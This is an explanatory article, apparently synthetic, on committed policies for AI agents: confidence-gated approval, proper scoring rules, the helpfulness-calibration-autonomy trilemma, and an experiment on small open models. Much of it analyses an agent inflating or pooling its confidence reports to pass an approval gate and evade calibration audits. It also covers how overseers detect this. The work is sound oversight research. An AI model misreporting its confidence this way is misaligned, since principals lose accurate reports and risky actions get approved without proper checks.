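# Committed policies for AI agents: feasibility maps, delegation rules and the trade-off between autonomy and human oversight

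## Principals, agents and rules fixed in advance

A committed policy for an AI agent is a set of rules that the person or organisation deploying the agent fixes before it starts work. The rules cover which actions the agent may take on its own, in which situations, and when it must pass the task to someone else. The agent cannot depart from them once it is running. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) formalised the idea in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. They prove that an agent cannot be fully helpful, fully accurate about its chances of success and fully autonomous at once if some tasks lie beyond its reliable competence and it gets permission to act based on the confidence it reports. They offer committed policies as one way to work within this limit.

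The case for fixing rules in advance starts with the weaknesses of the alternatives. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, sorting messages, drafting replies and declining meetings, dozens of items an hour. If she checks every item, she gives up the autonomy she wanted the agent for. If she only reviews the overall pattern occasionally, she may learn too late that the agent has been turning away mostly her own students, with a respectable reason each time. Baum and colleagues want her to write down four things before the agent starts: the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh where the rules run out, and the triggers for referring a matter to a human.

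The boundaries and the triggers closely resemble the two central parts of a committed policy. But Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a document completely, and they expect its author to revise it after each round of work. Lovén and colleagues take the list of permitted actions as given and work out its consequences.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the party who assigns work the principal and the party who does it the agent. The agent acts for the principal but has information the principal lacks, and may use it in ways the principal would not want. The standard example is a company's owner and its chief executive. The owner cannot observe the executive's actions in detail, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) explains in its account of the economist Bengt Holmström's work. In the late 1970s, Holmström proposed addressing this problem with a contract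 that links the executive's pay to relevant information.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of information problem between a principal and an agent. Under hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal cannot see whether the agent's conduct serves the principal's interests. Under hidden information, or adverse selection, the principal cannot fully judge the agent's abilities. Under non-verifiability, both sides may see what happened but cannot prove it to a court or a regulator. A committed policy deals mainly with hidden information, because the principal does not know an AI agent's chance of succeeding at a given task. If it did, it could approve every task whose chance of success was above its standard and refuse the rest, without asking the agent anything.

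LaCroix points out that, in the economic setting, opposed interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. With full information, a principal can in theory write a contract that gets even a self-interested agent to act as the principal wants. When information is incomplete, an agent that shares the principal's goals exactly can still do what the principal did not want.

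The analogy between an executive and an AI system has limits. An executive already has their own interests, whereas on LaCroix's account an AI system has no values apart from the objective its designers programmed, and the mismatch arises because nobody can specify that objective completely. Baum and colleagues also keep the economists' vocabulary, but they replace the assumption of rival interests with dispositions that diverge from what the principal set out. In the model of Lovén and colleagues, the conflict arises because the agent earns a reward for an accurate report and a further reward for getting its action approved. Training favours whichever reports earn the most, so the result is the same as if the model had looked up its chance of success and decided to misreport it, though they do not claim that a language model does so. Saying that such an agent "knows" or "wants" something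 is shorthand for this effect of training.

Imagine, then, a coding agent at work on a company's software, with the company as principal. The work falls into five kinds, and the figures are invented:

| Kind of task | Share of all tasks | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting edits | 40% | 0.98 |
| Test fixes | 25% | 0.90 |
| Dependency upgrades | 15% | 0.85 |
| Refactoring across modules | 12% | 0.65 |
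| Production database changes | 8% | 0.55 |

The company wants the agent to act alone only where its chance of success is at least 0.8. Every task has a reward of 1, which the agent collects only if it gets approval. Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and changes to the production database (the live one that customers depend on) fall below that threshold and together make up 20% of the work. Lovén and colleagues call such tasks binding, meaning that even the agent's best action has a true chance of success below the threshold.

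The paper cites a 2022 study as evidence that real deployments contain binding tasks. The study found language models substantially uncertain on 15 to 40% of tasks across a range of benchmarks. Models have improved a great deal since then and people give them harder work, so that range is a poor guide to current systems, but the argument only requires the share to be above zero.

In the model, the principal sees the task, the action, the agent's report and, afterwards, the outcome, but never the right-hand column. A company with only five uniform kinds of task could soon learn that column by counting successes. Real tasks vary more, so one refactoring may be far riskier than the next, and the agent may have signs of this that the company lacks.

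### Scoring a stated probability

The company can ask the agent for its chance of success, and the agent will report a number, *r*. For the report to be useful, the company needs a scoring rule, which is a formula for scoring the report once the task has succeeded or failed. The rule is strictly proper if, whatever the true chance is, reporting it gives a higher expected score than any other report.

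Some sensible-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the score is minus the distance between the report and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. On a task with a true chance of success of 0.6, a report of 0.6 scores −0.4 after a success and −0.6 after a failure, which averages −0.48. A report of 1 scores 0 after a success and −1 after a failure, which averages −0.4, so the agent does better by claiming to be certain.

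The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the distance instead:

S(r, ω) = −(r − ω)²

Here ω is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Take the same task, with a true chance of 0.6:

- A report of 0.6 earns −0.16 after a success and −0.36 after a failure. The expected score is 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24.
- A report of 0.8 earns −0.04 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. The expected score is 0.6 × (−0.04) + 0.4 × (−0.64) = −0.28.

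The overstatement costs 0.04. In general, if *p* is the true chance, the expected score is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term reflects the luck that remains in the task and is the same for every report. The penalty for misreporting is therefore (r − p)², which for this task is 0.2², or 0.04 again. Because the penalty grows with the square of the misstatement, it is small for small exaggerations. Overstating by 0.05 adds a penalty of 0.0025, a sixteenth of the penalty for overstating by 0.2. An agent that earns nothing from its report except the score still has no reason to exaggerate, but that changes once the report can also lead to a reward.

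### The approval gate and two senses of calibration

An approval gate determines whether an agent may act, based on the confidence the agent reports. Lovén and colleagues write it as a function q(r), the probability of approval when the agent reports confidence r. This probability may rise gradually with r. In the simplest case, a yes-or-no gate, q is 0 for reports below an approval threshold, r_min, and 1 for reports at or above it. In the coding example, r_min is 0.8.

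The gate screens tasks one by one, so Lovén and colleagues require the report to equal the true chance of success on every task. This is stricter than calibration in the usual sense, which requires only that, for example, nine in ten of all tasks given a report of 0.9 succeed.

The two senses can differ widely, as the coding agent shows. Its average chance of success, weighted by the shares in the table, is 0.8665. Suppose it reports 0.8665 for every task, from formatting edits to database changes. It is then perfectly calibrated on average, since 86.65% of its tasks succeed. But every report exceeds the 0.8 threshold, so the agent gets permission to change the production database even though its true chance of success there is 0.55.

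Lovén and colleagues call this pooling, and they concede that it means their impossibility result no longer holds under the weaker sense of calibration. They do not accept it as a solution, because the gate is meant to tell tasks apart and a report that is the same for every task gives no information about any of them. This seems right for the coding agent, whose company would learn no more from such reports than from a single yearly average.

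The Brier score penalises pooling. The coding agent's constant report scores about 0.019 worse per task than truthful reports would. Common calibration audits can miss pooling because they group similar reports into a bin and compare the bin's average report with its success rate, and here the two are exactly equal. From here on, "calibration" means per-task calibration.

### Moving first

Suppose the coding agent reports 0.78 for a dependency upgrade that the company urgently wants. Judging that case alone, the company may well approve it. If it does so often enough, the real threshold becomes 0.78, and training that rewards approval will favour reports of 0.78. The company may instead notice that suspiciously many reports sit at exactly 0.8 and start refusing them, after which reports of 0.82 become more common. Each side is then responding to its guess about the other's next move, so it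 is hard to predict what any given threshold will achieve.

Commitment removes this difficulty. In a Stackelberg game, a model of competing firms that the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published in 1934, a leader makes a move it cannot later revise, and a follower sees the move and responds. The leader can therefore work out the follower's best response to each rule it might adopt, and pick the rule whose consequences it likes best. Lovén and colleagues make the principal the leader, so it commits to the approval rule before the agent reports. The agent can still report whatever it likes, but the rule fixes in advance what each report will lead to.

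A committed policy binds the agent as well as the company. The company could commit itself by building the threshold into software that no manager can override, but the agent could still report 0.8 when its true chance is 0.65. To prevent this, the company needs another mechanism that blocks or voids the agent's departures from the policy. Lovén and colleagues assume that such a mechanism exists; they do not claim that the agent's own rewards would lead it to comply.

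### The parts of a committed policy

Their construction has four parts. The feasibility map, written Φ, is the set of context-action pairs, fixed in advance, in which the agent may act alone. For the coding agent, it might include applying a formatting edit but not running a change on the production database. The delegation rule determines when the agent acts and when it passes the task on. The delegate is whoever receives those tasks, whether a person, a stronger model or another decision-maker that both principal and agent trust. Enforcement is the mechanism that holds the agent to the map, the rule and a duty to report its chance of success truthfully.

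Three measures describe how well any such arrangement does. Helpfulness, H, is the average task reward of the chosen actions. Calibration, C, is the average expected score of the reports, which is highest when every report equals the true chance of success. Autonomy, A, is the average probability of approval, counting tasks the agent hands over as zero. Under a yes-or-no gate, A is the share of tasks that the agent carries out itself with approval.

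The literature uses "delegate" in two directions, so a call for "more delegation" could mean either more or less freedom for the agent. For economists, the principal delegates to the agent. Laffont and Martimort's textbook on incentives, for example, discusses a company that delegates a task to a single agent through a contract. Lovén and colleagues follow this usage when they place their model in the delegation tradition of Holmström's 1984 work, in which an uninformed principal commits to a decision rule based on an informed agent's reports. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, the agent "delegates when uncertain" to a human or a stronger model.

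Here, the principal is always the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that sets the rules, and the agent is the AI system that does the task. "Delegation" means only the principal's grant of authority to the agent. The agent "hands off" a task when it passes the task to the delegate instead of acting. As in Lovén and colleagues, the delegate is whoever receives the hand-off, never the agent itself.

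## An agent gated on its own reported confidence

If the company scores the coding agent's confidence reports and also uses them to grant permission, each report affects both the agent's score and whether it may act. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves for one family of strictly proper scoring rules that an agent rewarded only by its expected score does best by reporting honestly, whatever its private information. The proof does not cover payoffs that combine the score with other rewards, such as permission to act.

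### The confidence-gated decision problem

Lovén and colleagues call their model the confidence-gated decision problem. The principal announces an approval gate. The agent then sees a task, chooses an action and reports a confidence r. The gate approves the action with probability q(r), and the scoring rule compares the report with the outcome. For a given action, the agent's payoff is

V(r) = w_C · S(r, p) + w_A · q(r) · R

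S(r, p) is the expected score of a report r when the true chance of success is p. Under the Brier score, the part that depends on the report is −(r − p)². The weight w_C sets how much the agent gains from accuracy. R is the task reward of the chosen action, between 0 and 1, and w_A sets how much the agent gains when an action with that reward is approved, so approval of an action with R = 0 earns nothing. The weights affect the best report only through their ratio w_A/w_C, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

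In a trained model, the two weights come from the training objective. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, point out that a developer can lower the ratio by weighting accuracy more heavily, but that whoever sets the gate may not know the ratio. The company in the example did not train its coding agent, so it would have to estimate the ratio.

This payoff gives no weight to helpfulness. The model assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest task reward, so its only strategic choice is what to report. It also assumes that the agent receives a score whether or not the gate approves. But a real company that refuses a refactoring may never learn whether it would have succeeded, unless someone else makes the same change.

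The problem arises only when an agent privately knows its chance of success, reports its confidence, faces a gate that depends on the report and is scored on the report with a proper scoring rule. An agent that reports no confidence has nothing to inflate. A model trained only on human preferences has no scoring term, so if raters prefer confident answers, nothing in the objective limits its overconfidence. Lovén and colleagues treat this overconfidence as a different failure, which better training data could fix.

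### When inflation pays

Take a yes-or-no gate and a binding task, so that p is below r_min. If the agent reports p, it loses nothing on the score and the gate refuses. If it reports r_min, the gate approves, which earns w_A R, and the misstatement costs w_C (r_min − p)². A report between the two costs something and gains nothing, while a report above r_min costs more than r_min does for the same approval. The agent therefore compares only the honest report with the threshold itself, and inflation pays when

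w_A R > w_C (r_min − p)²

Suppose w_A/w_C is 0.03 for the coding agent, whose threshold is 0.8 and whose tasks all have a reward of 1. Approval is then worth 0.03 in units of the score.

| Kind of task | Share | True chance | Cost of reporting 0.8 | Best report | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting edits | 40% | 0.98 | not needed | 0.98 | approves |
| Test fixes | 25% | 0.90 | not needed | 0.90 | approves |
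| Dependency upgrades | 15% | 0.85 | not needed | 0.85 | approves |
| Refactoring across modules | 12% | 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.80 | approves |
| Production database changes | 8% | 0.55 | 0.0625 | 0.55 | refuses |

The gate approves 92% of tasks, although only 80% meet the company's standard. The agent inflates its reported confidence on refactoring because 0.0225 is below the ratio of 0.03, and reports honestly on database changes because 0.0625 is above it. It would report everything honestly if the ratio were below 0.0225, and get everything approved if the ratio were above 0.0625. The honest reports on database changes therefore give the company little evidence of how the agent would behave under different weights.

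The agent has the strongest incentive to misreport its confidence on tasks that fall just short of the threshold. At a ratio of 0.03, it inflates its report whenever its true chance of success is between 0.627 and the threshold, a gap of about 0.173. Wrongly approving these tasks does the least harm on average, so the Brier score gives some protection against the worst cases even though it doesn't keep the reports honest. A company that knows the ratio can also raise its threshold to offset the inflation.

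Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish uses in which the reported confidence only opens or closes the gate from uses in which it also informs another decision. The coding example is of the first kind, so an inflated report does harm only by letting through refactorings that should not have gone ahead. But if a clinician reads an inflated triage score, or an insurer uses an inflated risk estimate to set a premium, the number misleads them even when the gate's decision was correct.

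A gradual gate does not remove the incentive. If q is smooth and approval has a small weight, the best report is approximately

r = p + (w_A R / 2w_C) · q′(p)

where q′(p) is the slope of the gate at the true chance. The agent adds confidence until the next small increase costs as much in accuracy as it gains in approval. Consider a gate that approves with a probability equal to the report, so that its slope is 1 everywhere. At a ratio of 0.03 the coding agent adds 0.015 to every report. The company could simply subtract 0.015 again, as Lovén and Tarkoma note for straight-line gates under the Brier score. But this gate would approve a database change more than half the time and would occasionally refuse a formatting edit, so the company would have honest numbers after the correction and a poor filter.

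It was known before AI agents that rewarding the decision a report triggers can undermine the incentive for honest reporting that a proper score provides. Lovén and Tarkoma credit this result to Boutilier, to Othman and Sandholm, and to Chen and colleagues, and claim no novelty for it.

### Whether training would find the inflated report

The inflation condition identifies the report with the highest payoff, but a training process may fail to reach it. Under the yes-or-no gate, an agent that reports 0.65 for refactoring loses a little by moving to 0.66 and gains nothing, so a training method that takes only small steps that increase the payoff can stay at the honest report. The approval reward has no effect until the method tries a report of 0.8 or more.

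Training usually involves some random variation, which can lead the agent to try higher reports by chance. If reports scatter around 0.65, the few above 0.8 earn approval and pull the average upwards. Lovén and colleagues prove that this happens under the Brier score when the scatter is symmetric, has a single peak of a suitable shape and can reach any value. Confidence reports don't meet the last condition because they must lie between 0 and 1.

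The paper gives a counterexample for that case. With a true chance of 0.2, a threshold of 0.7 and bell-shaped scatter cut off at 0 and 1, overstating confidence has a higher payoff than honesty once the weight ratio exceeds 0.25. But at the honest setting, the training signal points downwards for ratios below about 7.6. Between those two ratios, training could therefore lead to understatement at first, even though overstatement has the highest payoff. For real systems, the condition is best read as describing where the pressure leads if training explores widely enough, and how widely a given run explores has to be determined empirically.

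### The three-way impossibility

The trilemma involves three measures, helpfulness H, calibration C and autonomy A. Lovén and colleagues prove that no policy can maximize all three at once when μ, the share of binding tasks, is above zero. For the coding agent, μ is 20%. The proof for a yes-or-no gate takes four steps.

1. Maximum helpfulness requires the agent to choose the most rewarding action on every task, apart from cases with zero probability.
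2. Maximum calibration requires it to report that action's true chance of success, because a strictly proper rule gives every other report a lower expected score.
3. On a binding task this true chance is below r_min, so the honest report is below r_min too.
4. The gate refuses every such report. The agent can therefore act with approval on at most a share 1 − μ of its tasks, which contradicts full autonomy.

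The ceiling on the coding agent's autonomy is 0.8. For a gradual gate, Lovén and colleagues define r_min as the lowest report at which approval is at least as likely as refusal. The gate may then still approve a binding task, but with a probability below one half, so autonomy cannot exceed 1 − μ/2, which is 0.9 for the coding agent.

This proof does not use the weights w_C and w_A. An agent with no wish for approval would face the same ceiling, because a fifth of the work does not meet the company's standard. The theorem is therefore nearly true by definition. The inflation condition matters more to the argument because it predicts which of the three goals goes unmet when the agent's rewards determine the outcome.

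Any two of the three are attainable under a yes-or-no gate, though one of the pairs needs an extra assumption.

An agent that gives up autonomy picks the best action each time and reports honestly. The gate approves 80% of its tasks but refuses refactoring and database changes. The agent still counts as perfectly helpful, because the measure evaluates the action it selects, whether or not the gate allows it. A manager would probably not call the agent maximally helpful if a fifth of the work were left undone. The definition does not specify what happens to the refused tasks.

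If the policy gives up calibration instead, the agent again picks the best action and reports either the true chance or 0.8, whichever is higher, so the gate approves everything. The reports on refactoring and database changes are too high by 0.15 and 0.25, which lowers the average score by only 0.0077 per task. A loss that small could easily go unnoticed under an overall accuracy target, even though the policy lets the agent alter a live database with a 45% chance of failure.

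The remaining policy keeps honest reports and full approval by choosing less ambitious actions. The agent might tidy a single module instead of refactoring across modules, or write a change to the production database and run it on a copy instead. If each substitute has a true chance of at least 0.8, the gate approves it on an honest report, but the company gets less than it asked for. This policy requires a sufficiently safe substitute for every binding task. Lovén and colleagues concede that when the only safe substitute is nearly trivial, the agent has in practice declined the task while formally acting alone.

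Such substitutes also expose a gap in the inflation argument. Suppose the single-module job has a reward of 0.4. At w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.03, doing it and reporting honestly earns 0.012 from approval and incurs no penalty from the (r − p)² term. Inflating the report on the full refactoring earns 0.03 − 0.0225, or 0.0075. An agent free to choose both its action and its report would therefore do the smaller job and report honestly. Any approvable substitute with a reward above 0.25 would beat inflation here. The model excludes this choice by fixing the action at the most rewarding one, which Lovén and colleagues acknowledge when they analyse the best gate. An observer should therefore expect some agents under a confidence gate to choose safer tasks and others to overstate their confidence, depending on how rewarding the safe alternatives are.

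Lovén and colleagues suggest that the right compromise depends on the deployment. Inflated reports may be acceptable on a developer's own machine, we are told, where mistakes spread little, but shared infrastructure needs honest reports and reduced autonomy, and safety-critical systems may need less ambitious actions. They also read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as mandating honest reports and reduced autonomy. This goes further than the text, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems but sets no standard for confidence reports.

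### Calibration only on average

The second step of the proof fails if the company asks only that reports match success rates on average. An agent that always chooses the best action and reports its overall success rate of 0.8665 then meets all three goals at once.

Reporting the same confidence for every task would arouse suspicion, but the agent can be less conspicuous by giving only some kinds of task the same figure. Suppose it reports honestly on test fixes and dependency upgrades, but reports 0.857 for formatting edits, refactoring and database changes, which together succeed 85.7% of the time. An auditor would find three different reported figures, each matching the success rate of the tasks that received it.

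The gate does no better with this reported confidence than it would with a constant. If the company approves actions reported at 0.857, it allows database changes that succeed 55% of the time, but if it refuses them, it blocks formatting edits that succeed 98% of the time.

To calculate the loss, we can follow Lovén and Tarkoma and value each approval by how far the true chance of success exceeds the principal's break-even point. If that point is 0.8 and a success is worth 1 more than a failure, the gate yields an average gain of 0.1045 per task with honest reports. The gain falls to 0.0865 with the agent that inflates only on refactoring, and to 0.0665 with pooled reports that all clear the gate. The company would get the same 0.0665 by approving everything without asking for a report.

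Under the Brier score, full pooling leaves the coding agent worse off at a ratio of 0.03, because the agent loses about 0.019 per task by giving a constant report and gains only 0.006 from the extra approvals. Pooling becomes attractive when the company audits averages instead of scoring each task.

### The cost of detecting inflation

A company that keeps records to catch inflated reports can't rely on a single outcome, because a refactoring honestly reported at 0.8 can still fail. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, a report of 0.8 from an agent whose true chance of success is 0.65 looks the same as an honest report from a more capable agent.

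The records have to show that tasks reported at one rate succeed at another. Let Δ be the inflation, the amount by which the report exceeds the true chance. Lovén and colleagues consider a test that places a cut-off halfway between the two rates and accuses the agent if its success rate falls below it. For refactoring the cut-off is 0.725. If the company wants at most a probability ε of accusing an honest agent, and the same probability of missing an inflating one, then

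K = 2 ln(1/ε) / Δ²

observations suffice. With ε at 5% and Δ at 0.15, this gives 267. An inflation of 0.25 needs only 96, while an inflation of 0.05 needs 2,397. Cutting the exaggeration to a third multiplies the required observations by nine.

The formula comes from a general inequality and is conservative. An ordinary normal approximation for success rates of 0.8 and 0.65 gives a requirement closer to 93. Lovén and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the requirement grows with 1/Δ² whatever test is used, as long as the reports stay away from 0 and 1. It grows more slowly, as 1/Δ, only when inflated reports pile up at complete certainty.

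Refactoring makes up 12% of the coding agent's work, so the company would see about 2,225 tasks before it had the 267 refactorings it needs. It must also know to examine refactoring separately. Over all approved tasks, reported confidence averages 91.4% and the success rate is 89.4%. By the same formula, the company would need about 15,700 approved tasks to detect that gap of two percentage points.

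Other evidence may arrive sooner. Lovén and Tarkoma note that if many agents report on the same situation and the inflating ones all settle on one figure, that cluster can reveal them. The overseer must know how honest reports would be spread and have some way to act on the discovery. Lovén and Tarkoma's model has no penalty, so an agent in it loses nothing if caught. A company that could credibly withdraw permission after a bad record would weaken the incentive to inflate, but neither paper works out the equilibrium of such a repeated relationship.

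### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested for the predicted pressure in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They gave it 100 tasks with checkable answers: 40 in arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, 30 on factual knowledge and 30 in programming, each group split evenly between easier and harder items. They estimated its true chance of success on each task by running it 20 times with random seeds that they kept out of the main experiment. At an approval threshold of 0.7, 72 of the 100 tasks were binding.

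The experiment used best-of-N selection. The model produced N answers to a task, each with a confidence figure, and a program kept the answer with the highest payoff. The payoff combined the Brier score with a bonus for any confidence at or above the threshold. The researchers tested six values of N from 1 to 32, six weight ratios from 0 to 4, and thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They ran every combination with five random seeds, which made 540 configurations.

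Accuracy was measured by the Brier loss, the Brier score without its minus sign, so lower is better. With 32 answers to choose from, raising the ratio from 0 to 4 increased the loss by 41.2%. At a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected reports on binding tasks fell between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% when the model gave only one answer. In the control condition without an approval bonus, choosing among 32 answers cut the loss by 50.3% compared with taking a single answer, so selection alone did not cause the increase in loss.

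Those percentages imply a loss of about 0.55 for a single answer, 0.27 for the best of 32 without the bonus and 0.39 with the largest bonus. Pressure from the gate removed part of the benefit of selection, but the selected reports were still more accurate than the unselected ones. The 41.2% is a loss relative to what selection could have achieved.

Another of the five predictions was that inflation would grow with the weight ratio. It did, and levelled off once the ratio reached 1. This fits the inflation condition, since raising a report to a threshold of 0.7 adds at most 0.49 to the Brier penalty, and once the bonus outweighs that penalty, increasing it further should cause no more inflation. The last prediction was that inflation would concentrate on binding tasks. It did, but the same contrast appeared when the program chose answers at random. The contrast therefore reflects the model's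 existing overconfidence on hard tasks and gives little support to the proposed mechanism. The other signs of pressure vanished under random choice, as they should have.

Repeating the full protocol on two more small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, led to the same five statistical decisions. Yi, a reserve named in advance, replaced Mistral 7B after Mistral failed a preset check on whether a program could read its answers. The rising trend in inflation was significant on both new models but was the weakest of the five results.

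The main weakness of the design is that the selection program used the correct answers to score each candidate against the actual outcome, which no agent can do when it asks for permission. Lovén and colleagues argue that scoring against the actual outcome favours the same report, on average, as scoring against the true chance. They did not run the obvious check of scoring candidates against the chances estimated from the earlier runs. Access to the answers also lets the program select correct solutions to hard tasks, so some of the confidence counted as inflation relative to the model's usual success rate may belong to correct answers. This objection does not apply to the rise in Brier loss, because Brier loss compares each selected report with its own outcome.

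Results under two alternative selection rules suggest that the cluster just above the threshold depends on the design. When the program scored candidates without the answers, using a substitute formula that favours extreme reports, only 2.5% of selected reports on binding tasks fell in that range, and most were above it. A rule that preferred higher reports among those clearing the gate also removed the cluster at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Under this second rule, a bonus for clearing the gate still worsened the Brier loss.

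The confidence figures also need careful interpretation. The researchers first asked the model to state its confidence, and it gave 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest, regardless of difficulty. They then instead averaged the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text in an answer. That average varies enough to analyse, but it mixes confidence in the solution with confidence in the wording and layout, and it isn't something the model reported to a principal.

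Lovén and colleagues set their criteria before generating data but later revised two of the five test specifications, the ones for the rise in Brier loss and the trend in inflation. They disclosed the change and archived both versions. The effects are large enough that sampling error is not the main concern.

The experiment did not train any models. A program that rewards clearing a threshold and then selects the highest-scoring candidates will tend to select candidates that clear it, so the results confirm that the payoff has the predicted shape when applied to real model output. They do not show that a model trained on that payoff would learn to inflate its reported confidence, and the three models tested are far weaker than the agents companies now deploy. No arm of the experiment tested a committed policy, because the program never handed off a task and nothing enforced honest reports.

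## The committed policy of Lovén and colleagues

When an approval gate blocks a change to the production database, nobody makes the change, whereas under a committed policy the agent hands it to a delegate, who makes it. Lovén and colleagues build on the model behind their impossibility result, keeping its approval gate, its scoring rule and the agent's private knowledge. They add a feasibility map Φ, the option of handing off to a delegate, and a mechanism that forces the agent to follow the rules.

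### The procedure

In each situation s, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It finds the best action, a*(s), which is the one with the highest task reward.
2. It checks that the pair (s, a*(s)) is in Φ and that the action's true chance of success, p(s, a*(s)), is at least r_min.
3. If both conditions hold, it carries out the action alone. Otherwise it hands the task to the delegate.
4. Either way, it reports p(s, a*(s)).

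Steps 2 and 3 form the delegation rule, which depends only on whether the best action is in the map Φ. If it isn't, the agent must hand off, even if the map contains another action that is almost as good. The principal chooses which pairs to include in the map, and could include all or none of them.

For the coding company, the delegate might be a senior engineer. Lovén and colleagues prove a result about the agent, the company and the engineer together. The result does not assume that the company could have worked out the best action or its chance of success by itself, which would contradict the premise that the agent knows more than the company.

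### Measures that include the delegate's work

The original model lets the agent abstain, but abstaining has zero reward and zero chance of success, so the work is lost. Lovén and colleagues add a separate hand-off action, a_del, and write exec(s, a) for the action that is actually performed. If the agent chooses an ordinary action a, exec(s, a) = a. If it chooses a_del, exec(s, a_del) = a*(s), because the delegate performs the best action.

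The three measures become:

- H+ is the average of R(s, exec(s, a)), the task reward of whatever action somebody performs.
- C+ is the average of S(r, p(s, exec(s, a))), the expected score of the report, measured against the success chance of that same action.
- A+ is the average of q(r), the probability of approval, with every hand-off counted as zero.

When the engineer takes over a refactoring, it therefore still counts fully toward helpfulness and the agent is still scored on its report, but the refactoring adds nothing to autonomy. If the agent never hands off a task, the new measures equal the old ones.

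### Theorem 35 and its proof

Take a yes-or-no gate, a competent delegate and complete enforcement. Theorem 35, which Lovén and colleagues call the Commitment Resolution, then gives the committed policy these values:

H+ = H*

C+ = C*

A+ = 1 − Pr(binding or outside the map)

H* is the highest helpfulness any policy can reach. C* is the highest average score that any reports could earn, given the actions performed. The probability in the last line is the share of tasks whose best action has a success chance below r_min, or lies outside Φ, or both.

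The proof takes the measures one at a time.

*Helpfulness.* The agent performs the best action, a*(s), on the tasks it keeps, and the delegate performs it on the others, so H+ is at its maximum.

*Calibration.* The report is always p(s, a*(s)), the true chance of the action performed. The scoring rule is strictly proper, so no other report has a higher expected score.

*Autonomy.* The agent keeps exactly those tasks that are neither binding nor outside the map. On each of them, its honest report is at least r_min and the gate approves. Every hand-off counts as zero, so A+ is the share of tasks the agent keeps.

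Now suppose the coding company keeps refactoring in Φ but leaves out dependency upgrades, because they bring in code written by outsiders, and database changes, because a failed one is hard to undo.

| Kind of task | Share | True chance | In Φ? | At least 0.8? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting edits | 40% | 0.98 | yes | yes | agent |
| Test fixes | 25% | 0.90 | yes | yes | agent |
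| Dependency upgrades | 15% | 0.85 | no | yes | delegate |
| Refactoring across modules | 12% | 0.65 | yes | no | delegate |
| Production database changes | 8% | 0.55 | no | no | delegate |

Binding tasks make up 20% of the work and excluded tasks 23%. Database changes belong to both groups, so the two groups together cover 35%, which leaves A+ at 65%. A+ cannot exceed 80%, because binding tasks are unsafe for the agent to keep under any map. Leaving out upgrades reduces autonomy by 15 percentage points, but leaving out database changes does not reduce it, because the agent would hand them off anyway.

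The policy therefore remains subject to the impossibility. It gives up autonomy, as does an honest agent behind an ordinary gate. The ordinary gate leaves the company with 80% of the available reward and 20% of the work undone, whereas under this policy the engineer collects the remaining reward.

### What the delegate contributes

Lovén and colleagues assume that the delegate performs the best action at the same expected reward as an ideal agent working alone, but they concede that this can fail in practice. If the engineer delivers only 80% of the reward, the company's helpfulness is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8, or 0.93. Putting upgrades back into the map would reduce the engineer's share of the work to 20% and raise helpfulness to 0.96. With a weak delegate, a needless hand-off therefore reduces both helpfulness and autonomy. Evidence is needed to determine whether human reviewers meet the required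 standard, and research on classifiers that defer to people is relevant.

The definitions also don't account for a delegate who is better than the agent, because reward and the chance of success depend on the situation and the action, not on who performs it. Under these definitions, an engineer who takes over a database change succeeds 55% of the time, just as the agent would. If engineers in fact succeeded at 95% of everything the agent handed them, the success rate across all tasks would be about 95%, compared with 87% if the agent did everything itself. H+ is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this improvement, which is the main reason to involve an engineer.

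A skilled engineer would also cause problems for C+. Suppose the agent honestly reports a 0.65 chance of completing a refactoring itself, then hands it to an engineer who succeeds 95% of the time. The report is 0.30 below the success rate it is scored against, which adds a penalty of 0.09. Training on such scores would favour reporting the engineer's chance of success on tasks the agent hands off and its own chance on the rest.

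Careless delegates also pass the formal test. Lovén and colleagues cite reviewers who rubber-stamp uncertain cases as an example of weak delegation that lowers helpfulness. This is sensible, but their definition does not capture it. H+ measures only whether somebody performs the best action, and a reviewer who approves the agent's best action without scrutiny ensures that somebody does.

If a hand-off changes neither the reward nor the success chance, the company has no reason to set a threshold in the first place. Lovén and Tarkoma supply a reason in their companion paper by giving the hand-off a value of its own. Let u_s and u_f be what the principal gains when the agent's action succeeds or fails, and u_d what it gains by sending the task to the delegate. The principal breaks even when the agent's chance of success is

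p_min = (u_d − u_f) / (u_s − u_f)

If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the break-even point equals the value of a hand-off. If a company's engineers succeed 95% of the time and their time costs the equivalent of 0.15 per task, the break-even point is 0.8. If engineers never failed and cost nothing, the break-even point would be 1, and the company should not let the agent act alone on any task that could go wrong.

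### What enforcement would have to know

Some departures from the policy are easy to catch. The company sees the situation and the action, so software can compare a proposed database change with the map and stop it if the map doesn't allow it.

Refactoring is harder because it lies inside the map. Only the agent knows that its chance is 0.65 and not 0.85, so nobody else can tell whether it should have handed the task off. A verifier that could check each report against the true chance would already have the number the company wants, so the company could use that number and stop asking the agent.

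Past records cannot replace such a verifier. The test described earlier takes 267 refactorings to detect an inflation of 0.15, and by then the agent has carried them out. Lovén and colleagues therefore assume enforcement instead of deriving it from detection. They also do not claim in Theorem 35 that the policy is incentive compatible. Following it need not serve the agent's own interest, and in the coding example it does not. If a hand-off earns the agent no approval reward, the agent is 0.0075 better off reporting 0.8 and doing the refactoring itself than reporting 0.65 and handing it off.

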